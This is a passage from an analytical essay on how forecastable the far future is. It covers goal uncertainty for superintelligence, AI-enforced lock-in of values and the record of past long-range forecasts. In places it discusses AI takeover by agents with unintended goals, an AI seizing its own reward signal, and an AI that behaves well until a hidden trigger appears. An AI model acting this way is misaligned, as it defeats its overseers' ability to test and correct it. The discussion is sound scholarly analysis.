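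We can now say more exactly how the two worlds differ. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict Y, the percentage of the Earth's land that will be wilderness in the year 3000. Let G be the goal of whoever ends up in charge. Statisticians measure uncertainty about a number by its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The law of total variance divides it into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G])

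The first part of the sum is the uncertainty she would still have, on average, if she knew the goal, and the second is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing it.

Suppose that in a world run by people, either conservationists or developers will prevail, with equal probability. Neither group has much control over what happens during a thousand years of wars, migrations and crop failures. The average result is 55% wilderness if the conservationists prevail and 45% if the developers do, with a standard deviation of 20 points in both cases. Now suppose that in a world run by a capable AI, one possible goal leads to 90% wilderness and the other to 10%, and that the AI gets within about two points of its target.

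| World | Variance left once the goal is known | Variance from not knowing the goal | Total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in charge | 400 | 25 | 425 | 21 |
| AI in charge, goals equally likely | 4 | 1,600 | 1,604 | 40 |
| AI in charge, forecaster 95% sure of the goal | 4 | 304 | 308 | 18 |
| AI in charge, goals with targets of 45% and 55% | 4 | 25 | 29 | 5 |

So either world can be more forecastable. With these numbers, the forecaster has to be about 93% sure of the AI's goal before she can predict its world better than the human one. But she does not need to know the goal if the possible goals lead to nearly the same amount of wilderness. This is why behaviour common to many goals matters so much. The same AI could be easy to forecast on one question, such as whether it will expand into space, and very hard on another.

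Learning about goals also helps the forecaster far more in the AI's world. Finding out which of the two equally likely goals the AI had would remove over 99% of the variance, whereas finding out whether conservationists or developers would prevail would remove only about 6%.

However, variance can make the AI's world look less forecastable than it is. If the spread around each target is bell-shaped, a forecaster who has no idea which goal the AI has can still practically rule out everything between 16% and 84% wilderness, a range that contains about 90% of the probability in the human world. She still does not know which of the two opposite outcomes to expect.

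### Whether we could find out the goal

Bostrom suggests two ways to predict a particular superintelligence's goals. If its designers know how to give it a goal, we can try to predict which one they will choose. If engineers make it by copying a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Nobody has copied a human brain, so for now we have to use the first method.

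Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that designers will succeed, and they title the fourth chapter of their book "You Don't Get What You Train For". Chess programmers can write down exactly what counts as checkmate, but developers do not write a modern AI's goals into it. They adjust the system until it scores well, and more than one goal could produce the same scores.

An example Bostrom gave in 1997 shows how much this could matter. Suppose we reward a superintelligence with pleasure for solving physics problems, and it gains complete knowledge of itself and control over its own workings. If it wants the pleasure, it will switch the pleasure on directly and stop solving physics problems, whereas it has no reason to do this if it wants the solutions. The two systems might behave identically until they gain that control.

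Yudkowsky and Soares still make a firm forecast, as the title of their book shows. They think nearly everything a superintelligence might want would lead to human extinction, though they don't claim to know what it would want. In terms of the law of total variance, they think not knowing the goal adds little uncertainty about whether humans would survive. Their forecast therefore depends on the claim that so many different goals lead to extinction, and Gallow's work suggests we can't establish that claim just by thinking about what rational agents do.

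A superintelligence may also have no stable goal to discover. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave several models from 2025 the same questions and programming tasks, usually at least 30 times each. A model that makes the same mistake every time might be pursuing the wrong goal, but one whose mistakes vary is erratic. The researchers found that the erratic share of the errors grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent, so the result isn't only due to harder questions taking longer. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

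These measurements split a model's errors around a known correct answer, so they do not directly measure a forecaster's uncertainty about an unknown goal. But an erratic AI would be harder to forecast even if we knew its goal. If the AI in the wilderness example missed its target by 20 points instead of two, the total variance would rise from 1,604 to 2,000. The outcome would then be uncertain both because we don't know the AI's goal and because the AI, like the human world, lacks control over where it ends up.

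*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* notes that a model could make very few errors and still count as very inconsistent if those errors were random. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the paper's experiments leave its conclusion unsettled. For long-range forecasts, whether an AI can correct its mistakes probably matters more than how random they are. A driver who sometimes takes a wrong turn still reaches the airport if she notices and turns back. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the random part of the error in proportion to the number of attempts. But they also point out that many actions in the real world are irreversible, so an AI can't always make several attempts and average the results.

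### From a known goal to a known destination

Even if we knew a superintelligence's goal, we might not know what would satisfy it, as Bostrom granted in 1998. If it wants as much pleasure as possible, the result depends on whether computers can feel pleasure. It might fill the reachable universe with computers if they can, or with living creatures if they can't. Bostrom argued that such philosophical questions could therefore have practical value for prediction. Philosophers have not settled this one, so even a forecaster certain of the goal would have to divide her probability between two very different worlds.

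There might also be several superintelligences with different goals. Knowing that both players want to win does not help us predict the outcome of a chess game between equals. Rivals can also end up with an outcome none of them wanted, as when an arms race leaves every country involved poorer and no safer. Bostrom accepts that powerful rivals complicate his forecasts in ways we do not yet understand.

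But if the rivals could make and keep a bargain, having more of them might help the forecaster. Suppose 16 AIs divide the Earth's land equally, and each independently has an even chance of wanting 90% or 10% wilderness on its share. The goals partly cancel out, so the variance falls from about 1,600 with one AI to about 100, well below the human world's 425. The goals would not cancel out if all 16 AIs were copies of one model or had picked up the same goal from similar training. The forecaster would also have to be confident that the bargain would hold.

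Even a single agent's values might change. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to keep its present goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops wanting to, and Gallow's calculations support him. But Bostrom also gives exceptions, such as an agent that makes itself value keeping promises so that others will trade with it, or one that simply wants to become more compassionate. People do something similar when they decide to have a child they do not love yet but expect to love later. An agent could prevent such changes for centuries only if it wanted to, and its ability to do so would depend partly on technology.

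Changes of this kind would not always make forecasting harder. If careful reflection led agents with very different values to the same conclusion, we would not need to know their original values, though we would need to foresee the conclusion. If reflection led them to different conclusions, the outcome could depend on small differences in their original values that nobody can measure.

The goals that would make the future easiest to forecast, like Bostrom's park benches, may be goals nobody should choose. Designers who cared about people would more likely tell a superintelligence to find out what people would want after careful thought, or to leave the most important decisions to people. If this worked, the AI would do what people asked, but a forecaster today would still have to work out what they would ask for.

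## How AI could fix the long-run future in place

Even if AIs do whatever people ask, people might ask them to make some decision permanent. Rulers have often wanted their laws or religion to last forever, but none has succeeded. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which the research group Forethought published, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could keep almost any chosen goal in force for millions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but is not necessarily superintelligent.

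They define lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, so to claim that AI could cause lock-in is to claim that it could make such a feature more forecastable. The philosopher Toby Ord had instead defined lock-in as the point after which key features become almost impossible to change. But a feature can be just as settled when someone could still change it, as when a ruler is able to change a law but certain never to do so.

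Finnveden and colleagues measure the uncertainty in this definition from the position of an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats the weather and the genes of unborn people as random. They think that the outcome is open now but could become determined fairly soon, making it possible to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years. They argue only that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely.

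### Why regimes have not lasted

They attribute past instability to four causes. Outsiders interfere, as when the Allies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Rulers grow old and die, and their successors want different things. New technologies favour new values, as when farming favoured hierarchy and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finally, soldiers or citizens rebel.

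It is unclear how much ageing matters. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because a new leader can change a regime's goals without ending the regime.

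### How AI could remove the causes

To last, an institution must preserve an understanding of its purpose. Writing helps, but it preserves little of what the writer thought, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about technologies they never imagined. An institution could instead store an entire AI that had studied the institution's goal in detail, and consult it about new cases. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

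The stored AI would be a computer file, and computers can correct errors in files. An example in the forum discussion *AGI and lock in* uses a petabyte of data, or 8 × 10^15 bits. On ordinary hardware, each bit has a chance of about 1.5 × 10^−11 of flipping on a given day. Over a billion years, a single bit has only a 0.4% chance of never flipping.

Suppose the computer stores every bit three times and resets all three copies to the majority value once a day. An error survives only if two of the three copies flip on the same day. The file would still have about two million wrong bits after a billion years. With five copies of each bit, three would have to flip on the same day, and the whole file would have a 99.99% chance of being perfect. Keeping five copies in each of five places, in case of earthquakes and other accidents, brings the total to 25. This would take a lot of storage for all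 of a civilisation's data but little for a few crucial files.

An institution that has preserved its goal still needs someone to carry it out. Human officials have their own ambitions, but AIs that shared the institution's goal could run its army and police without any risk of a coup. These AIs would have to keep learning about the world, however, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that for important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, tell them the facts in different orders, and let them vote. Copies that had learned less could supervise AIs working on long projects. If some argument reliably changed the AIs' goals, the institution could keep them away from it, in the extreme case by halting philosophy or all technical progress.

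The institution would also have to prevent disruption from outside. Here they assume it has no military or economic rival, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. It would have to stop everyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming a rival, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade. If that continued for thirty years, the watchers would cost about 3% of today's output. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

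People could also lock in a democratic constitution rather than a tyranny, and leave everything else to the voters. A forecaster would then know that there will be elections in the year 3000, but not who will win them.

### A dynasty and an AI institution

The formula for the lifetime of a state of affairs shows how much each cause matters. If the causes act independently, their yearly risks add up, so the chance of lasting t years is about

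e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)t)

Suppose a human dynasty has the same total risk as the empires in Ciliberti's data, 0.34% a year. We can split this, using invented figures, into 0.12 percentage points from outside attack, 0.10 from succession, 0.08 from rebellion and 0.04 from new technology. For an AI institution without rivals, we can use Ord's estimate of the risk that natural disasters destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation, which is one in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million a year.

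| Regime | Causes of failure that remain | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dynasty | Attack, succession, rebellion, new technology | 0.34% | 3% |
| Dynasty whose ruler never ages | Attack, rebellion, new technology | 0.24% | 9% |
| AI institution with armed rivals | Attack | 0.12% | 30% |
| AI institution without rivals | Natural disaster | 0.0001% | 99.9% |

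Removing one cause of an institution's collapse helps only a little while the others remain. Even an institution whose AIs never die or rebel would probably fall within a thousand years if its rivals were as dangerous as those of past empires.

A forecaster should not adopt the 99.9% figure, because it holds only if every step of the argument works. If she gives that a 20% chance, and thinks that otherwise an AI institution would fail as often as an empire, her probability should be about 23%. Finnveden and colleagues consider the steps about copying and dominance solid, but are less sure that AIs would stay loyal. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve that by stagnating completely.

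### Control that extends itself

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also from Forethought, MacAskill responds to the view that our actions have no lasting effect on the far future unless they prevent extinction. He extends the argument with several ways the winners of the next few decades could keep control.

AI could help fix the long-run future in place by making rulers immortal. If Stalin could have copied his mind into a computer in the 1950s, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy of him. Rulers could also choose the preferences of the AIs they build, and perhaps of children, so a dictatorship might need no surveillance because all its citizens sincerely supported it. Designing new minds could fix values in place even without a dictator. If moral progress depends on each generation questioning the last, parents who designed their children to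 agree with them would end it.

People might also modify their own minds. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes his faith immune to any evidence. But the same technology would let other people change their minds more often, and those who stayed adaptable might do better than those who didn't. Self-modification therefore seems to fix the future in place only if the people who make their views permanent also hold secure power.

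If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them. MacAskill thinks that the energy the Sun gives off in minutes or hours would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Groups could therefore start claiming star systems soon after AI speeds up industry. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a better way to attack. The defenders' advantage in space would last if it still held at technological maturity, when there are no more weapons to invent.

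None of this has to be ready at the start. A government that can secure its position for ten years might use that time to develop the means to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period is twice as long as the last, and the government has a 95% chance of getting through each one. Seven periods cover 1,270 years, and its chance of surviving them all is 0.95^7, or about 70%. Its chance of lasting more than a million years is 42%. If it instead faced the same 5% risk every ten years, its chance of lasting 1,270 years would be about 0.15%.

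The doubling is the weak point in this calculation, because past governments also used their power to entrench themselves, yet premodern states became more likely to fail over their first two centuries. MacAskill's argument depends on AI changing that pattern. He thinks it could because each of the old causes of failure would become a technical problem that a government with superintelligent advisers could work on.

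A society can end up locked in without being eager for it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will eventually enter one. A 0.1% chance each year gives a 63% chance over a thousand years. People could avoid this by lowering the yearly chance to near zero and keeping it there, but that would itself require a lasting institution.

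### Lock-in without AI

Finnveden and colleagues think that the right combination of technologies other than AI might be enough to fix the long-run future in place, and molecular nanotechnology could supply many of them. Tiny medical machines might stop ageing. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), also thinks that science could probably end ageing without "digital people", his term for people who exist as software. Cheap sensors could make it possible to monitor everyone, self-copying factories could make one country too powerful to challenge, and probes could be used to claim other stars. Once engineers reached the physical limits of what can be built, new machines would no longer upset the balance of power.

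But somebody has to study what the sensors record and command the weapons. If those people are human, a ruler depends on their loyalty, and over centuries some of them will come to want something else. The ruler may too, since people's views change over a normal lifetime and nobody knows how they would change over eight hundred years. On the invented figures above, a world government with an unageing ruler and no rivals would still face a 0.12% yearly risk from rebellion and new technology, which gives it a 30% chance of lasting a thousand years. That is ten times an ordinary dynasty's chance but far below 99.9%.

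Nanotechnology without AI would therefore leave the main sources of human change in place, except that machines small enough to repair brain cells might also be able to alter them. A government that used such machines to make its guards incapable of disloyalty might last almost as long as one run by AIs. But the nanotechnology world was supposed to be easier to foresee because its people would have the minds we know, and forecasters would then lose that advantage.

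Hanson thinks lock-in might need neither technology. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he argues that the main danger ahead is a stable, restrictive world government. He bases this on long trends: trade and travel have been merging the world's cultures, and states have become larger, more capable and more centralised. But he also notes that empires have consistently risen and fallen, and in *Will World Government Rot?* he asks whether a global system would decay too.

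In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Robin Hanson admits that he had missed the most worrying case, a world government that is competent but has bad values. It might use futarchy, his proposal for choosing policies by betting markets, to pursue some goal that people hold sacred. The markets would keep the government effective even if the goal was terrible. If people wrote the goal down as a set of measurable targets, a forecaster could read them, but still wouldn't know whether forty generations would go on accepting them. Loyal AIs would largely remove that uncertainty.

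### Hanson and Karnofsky on competition

Karnofsky suggested in his series *The Most Important Century* that advanced technology could produce societies that stay the same for billions of years. Hanson objected on his blog that societies would keep competing with one another. Karnofsky agreed in his reply that competition is the source of change technology seems least likely to remove. A government might control everything within its borders and still face attack from outside.

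But he saw three ways in which military competition might end. A country that developed advanced AI a few months before its rivals might gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries, and nobody could then challenge it. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might turn out to be easy to defend.

Karnofsky also noted that competition could make the future more predictable. Hanson expected competition to fill the world with beings whose numbers would grow until they had to work nearly all the time to survive. If he was right, we could describe the typical inhabitant of the distant future without knowing who won any particular war. His objection is therefore a much stronger argument against deliberate lock-in than against foresight. Karnofsky's third possibility, in which people deliberately protect diversity and even randomness,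 would be harder to forecast.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson argued that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change a great deal. Biologists until recently thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria certainly compete. To fix its values everywhere, some power would have to take over. Hanson thought the only scenario in the book that might achieve this was a single AI rapidly outgrowing all of humanity, which he doubted would happen. He added that even a power that ruled Earth would probably face alien competitors in about a billion years.

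Hanson is right about immortality, but the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't rest on it, and his point about aliens doesn't matter for a forecast of the year 3000. The argument also doesn't require one AI to suddenly outgrow everyone else, because the major powers could create a dominant institution by agreement. AI might make agreement easier, since the powers could jointly design the AIs that enforce it and check that no side had tampered with them. Hanson himself thinks a world government is fairly likely eventually. If he is right, most of the case for lock-in holds despite his doubts about a sudden takeover.

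### Whether the goals would hold

Hanson also remarked that software is immortal and yet consistently rots. Error correction does not prevent this, because the rot comes from changes around the software. A program from 1995 may survive with every bit intact and still not run on any computer now on sale. A contributor to the online discussion *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* similarly complains that people credit error-correcting code with "a magical quality". Error correction can preserve an AI's instructions, but it can't ensure that following them will keep having the intended effects.

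A commenter on *AGI and lock in* described how a civilisation could fail to achieve a locked-in goal even though the file containing the goal never changed. In the example, the goal is to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of the civilisation's AIs finds a convincing but wrong argument that a new design of pleasure-producing matter would be twice as efficient. All the AIs share a flaw that makes them accept it, so they rebuild everything and produce something other than pleasure.

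Having several AIs vote would not help if they all shared the same flaw. If five AIs each have an independent 1% chance of accepting a bad argument, a majority accepts it about once in 100,000 cases, but with a shared flaw the chance stays at 1%. The author who replied largely agreed. A civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values will not know in advance where the thinking leads. It could avoid the problem by forbidding all its AIs to do anything that resembles philosophy, which the author called a bad idea. The commenter's broader complaint was that lock-in might be feasible only by giving up an enormous amount, such as 99% of what the future could have been worth. If so, fewer people would choose lock-in, and it would be less likely.

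All this assumes that people can give an AI the intended goal. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet do this reliably. They think a dominant institution would find it easier than today's developers do, because it could use AIs no more capable than humans, take as long as it liked, ban competitors, and test each AI in simulated crises.

However, some tests would be impossible to run. For example, an AI might behave well until it saw the prime factors of a certain enormous number, which the testers could not calculate but the AI could easily check. The institution would then have to inspect the AI's internal workings, or supervise it closely whenever something unprecedented appeared. If developers never solve the problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect AIs with unintended goals to end up in charge, so people would probably not regain control.

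Distance would make any goal harder to maintain. Ideally, one central authority would interpret an institution's complicated goal, but a colony a thousand light years away would wait two thousand years for an answer, so each colony would need its own copy of the interpreter. Finnveden and colleagues think that copies with stable values could each stay faithful to the goal independently, and could settle any differences by rules fixed before they were separated.

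This requires extreme reliability. If each of a million colonies had a one in 10,000 chance of drifting, about a hundred would drift. If one of those came to value expansion above everything else, it might eventually hold far more territory than its share, unless the others could defend themselves easily. But the problem is small for the year 3000, because no colony could be more than a thousand light years away by then and most would be much nearer.

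### A settled future may still be hard to read

MacAskill estimates that our uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, will fall by about a third this century on average, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is his judgement rather than a calculation from a model. By the law of total variance, this century's events would then account for about a third of our present uncertainty. Someone forecasting in 2100 would still face two-thirds of the variance, so their typical error would be only about 18% smaller than ours.

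If AI fixed the long-run future in place, the future would become easier to forecast, but too late to help anyone forecasting today. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. The comparison is a good answer to people who think that constant change in the past guarantees constant change in the future, but it doesn't help forecasters predict which outcome history will settle on.

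Lock-in can make some forecasts worse. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two philosophies of government prevails in each of the next hundred centuries. A forecaster can't say which will prevail in any particular century, but she can predict that each will prevail about half the time, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. If the winner of the first toss instead rules for all hundred centuries, each philosophy will prevail either always or never, and the standard deviation rises to 50 points. The first toss removes all uncertainty, but until then she can predict each philosophy's share of the centuries less accurately than she could without lock-in.

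We may be able to predict the long-run future better than chance, because an early lock-in would depend on countries, companies and ideas that we can already study. MacAskill suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may turn out to have shaped the very distant future, if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds its principles into institutions that AIs enforce.

Suppose that one of two blocs has a 70% chance of leading when lock-in becomes possible, and that the leader then has a one in three chance of fixing its values permanently. If it doesn't, each bloc's values are equally likely to prevail in the year 3000. Overall, the favoured bloc's values have about a 57% chance of prevailing, hardly better than a guess. That chance would be 67% if we knew this bloc would lead, and 33% if we knew the other would. The possibility of lock-in therefore improves our forecast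 for the year 3000 by only about seven points, even though which bloc leads changes the probability by about 33 points.

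## What the record of long-range forecasts shows

The example of the two blocs assumed that someone today could tell which bloc was more likely to lead. Past forecasts provide a partial test of how well people make such judgements. Since the 1960s, governments, think tanks and novelists have published thousands of forecasts for ten to fifty years ahead, and many of the dates have now passed.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

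Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far its grant-makers could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of past long-range forecasts and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, one group expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but did not say how accurate they had to be. Other forecasts are precise, but the records needed to check them are missing. In 1980, forecasters predicted that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but the researchers who tried to check this found figures only for other years.

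Few forecasters said how confident they were, so their accuracy is hard to judge. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who gave each prediction a 50% chance, but a bad one for someone who gave each 90%. We also can't easily tell how difficult the predictions were, because hardly anyone at the time put the same questions to educated non-specialists or extended the existing trend for comparison. And forecasters had little reason to take care when nobody planned to check their work. An exception is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who put dates up to 2050 on his predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and began scoring them every year in *Predictions Scorecard* (2019).

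One method may have a better record than another for reasons other than the method itself, because nobody assigned questions to methods at random. Muehlhauser was also unsure how much a grant-maker could learn from forecasts of election results or economic growth when the grant-maker's own questions were quite different. There is much more reason for this doubt when the questions are about the year 3000.

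### Collections of technology forecasts

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to grade the list, and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that Kahn and Wiener expected 90% to 95% to come true. Their wording is ambiguous, but they would have bet at five to one (about 83%) on some innovations in a separate "less likely" list, so they must have been more confident about the main list.

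Accuracy differed greatly between fields. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, a far higher share than in any other field. Kahn and Wiener rightly expected businesses everywhere to use computers, but they wrongly expected people to hibernate for months and engineers to dig with nuclear explosives.

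Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found the same advantage for computers and robots, though they could not explain it from their data. One possible reason is that computing has long, regular series of measurements that forecasters can extend. Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Asking experts worked best for predicting whether something would happen, and extending numerical trends worked best for predicting when. This is mildly encouraging for very long-run forecasts, where whether something happens matters much more than when it does.

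Their sample was small, at 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The article also describes an extension to 1,055 forecasts, in which those based on numerical trends and those with short horizons again did better. But the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

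Muehlhauser also commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. It counted a forecast as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Of the forecasts from numerical trends, 48% succeeded, compared with 16% of those from expert opinion. But all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so the low figure may reflect that report more than experts in general. By subject, 41% of forecasts about population succeeded, 37% of those about technology and 18% of those about the economy.

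Mullins also found that the success rate hardly changed with the length of the forecast. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the test allowed larger errors for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast could be three years out and still succeed, and a thirty-year forecast could be nine years out. The steady success rate therefore means that the typical error in the date grew roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast.

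Some of the forecasts also used terms that went out of date within a few decades, before anyone could check the forecasts. Several concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, and many gave figures for gross national product, which governments had largely replaced with another measure. Forecasts for the year 3000 that name countries would probably have the same problem.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

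Political forecasts have had a better test. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether various national borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last deadline passed in 2022. They chose these subjects because slow change gives forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

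Their main measure was the Brier score,

(f − x)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Tetlock and colleagues found that on questions about nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and generalists 0.057. Even at 25 years the specialists scored about 0.05. By then India, Pakistan and North Korea had tested weapons and declared themselves nuclear powers, so the answer to about 12% of the 25-year questions was yes. A forecaster who knew that figure in advance and gave it as the probability for every country would have scored 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.11. The specialists must therefore have known something about which countries were more likely to become nuclear powers. One wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers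 and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006.

On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, so expertise did not help. Errors also grew two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. If errors kept growing in the same way, then soon after fifty years forecasts about borders would be no better than always saying 50%. The specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons would still be better than that after a century.

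Over a longer period, though, it becomes easy again to predict whether a border will have changed. About 23% of the borders on the list changed within 25 years, which corresponds to a constant yearly risk of about 1%. At that rate, the chance that a particular border has changed reaches 50% after 68 years, when the outcome is hardest to predict, and exceeds 99.9% well before the year 3000. A forecaster can be almost certain that the border will have moved by then, but can't predict its new location.

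Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history. In 1997 the specialists gave a nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance on average, while the others gave it 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 on their forecasts of nuclear war, worse than the others' 0.73. A good record from quiet decades is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can judge the risk of a rare upheaval, such as the arrival of superintelligence or self-copying factories.

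### What technology can do and what people do with it

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky reported how often three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, had predicted the future correctly. He wanted to test people who had thought about the future but had not become famous for being right about it. He used predictions that the firm Arb Research had collected from the writers' non-fiction, limited to those that looked at least 30 years ahead. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%.

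Arb also separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture. Subtracting the technical predictions from the totals gives the following comparison.

| Writer | Technical predictions that came true | Economic and cultural predictions that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
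| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three did better on the technology than on its effects. Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use the screens of their telephones to study documents and read passages from books. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and the technical predictions may have been easier. Still, we would expect this pattern if Szabo was right that physics is a safer basis for prediction than theories about society.

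Karnofsky thought the overall record was fine for people who had put little work into their predictions. He said forecasters can be wildly overconfident and still make interesting predictions that come true about half the time. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu instead chose his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He judged their record quite bad and counted it as evidence against today's long-range predictions too, according to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*.

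Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, and a reader of Karnofsky's essay objected. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, so the prediction fails only if Heinlein meant that ordinary people would travel in space.

### Steam, atoms, molecules and AI

Someone who had traded in prediction markets for years commented on Muehlhauser's review, *How feasible is long range forecasting*, that the answer depends entirely on the subject. The most relevant subjects here are earlier technologies that transformed the world or were expected to.

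Britain was already industrialising when Thomas Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production can at best grow by its original amount in each 25-year period. After a century there would be 16 times as many people but only five times as much food. Hunger, disease or delayed marriage would therefore always hold the population down, and most people would stay poor.

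Malthus's theory that population growth would keep most people near subsistence described earlier centuries fairly well. But since he wrote, Britain's population has grown about sixfold and average income more than tenfold. Malthus did not foresee how much farming and trade would improve, or that richer parents would choose to have fewer children. The new machines were already in use, so he did not have to predict when they would arrive, but he still missed their largest social effect.

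In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons correctly calculated that if British coal consumption kept growing by 3.5% a year, it would reach about 2.6 billion tons in 1961. He was right that this could not happen, and British output peaked at under 300 million tons in 1913. But he wrongly concluded that the shortage would end the country's industrial growth, because he did not expect oil or anything else to replace coal.

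Forecasts of what was possible with nuclear energy improved suddenly after one discovery. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Five years later, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms. By March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had calculated that a bomb was feasible, though they badly underestimated how much uranium it would need. This fits Szabo's distinction, since Rutherford's judgement depended on a discovery that nobody had made yet, whereas Frisch and Peierls could work from known physics.

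Forecasts of how people would use the technology were much less reliable. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, said that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". A 1967 forecast put installed power in the European Economic Community at 3,700 megawatts in 1970 and 370,000 in 2000. Given their size, these figures must be for nuclear power, and the six countries then in the Community had only about a quarter of the forecast nuclear capacity in 2000. Kahn and Wiener expected power companies to build large numbers of fast-breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use, in the 1980s and 1990s, but only a handful were ever built. The reactors worked much as physicists had said they would, but they cost more than expected, and many voters did not want them.

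Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy thought 15 to 25 countries might have them at some point in the 1970s, but by 1980 only about seven did, counting India and Israel. The Franck Report, written in June 1945 by scientists in Chicago led by James Franck, was more accurate. It predicted that if the United States used the bomb without warning, an arms race would follow, and that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. This forecast was conditional, looked only a few years ahead, and relied on the easy prediction that a frightened rival would try to catch up.

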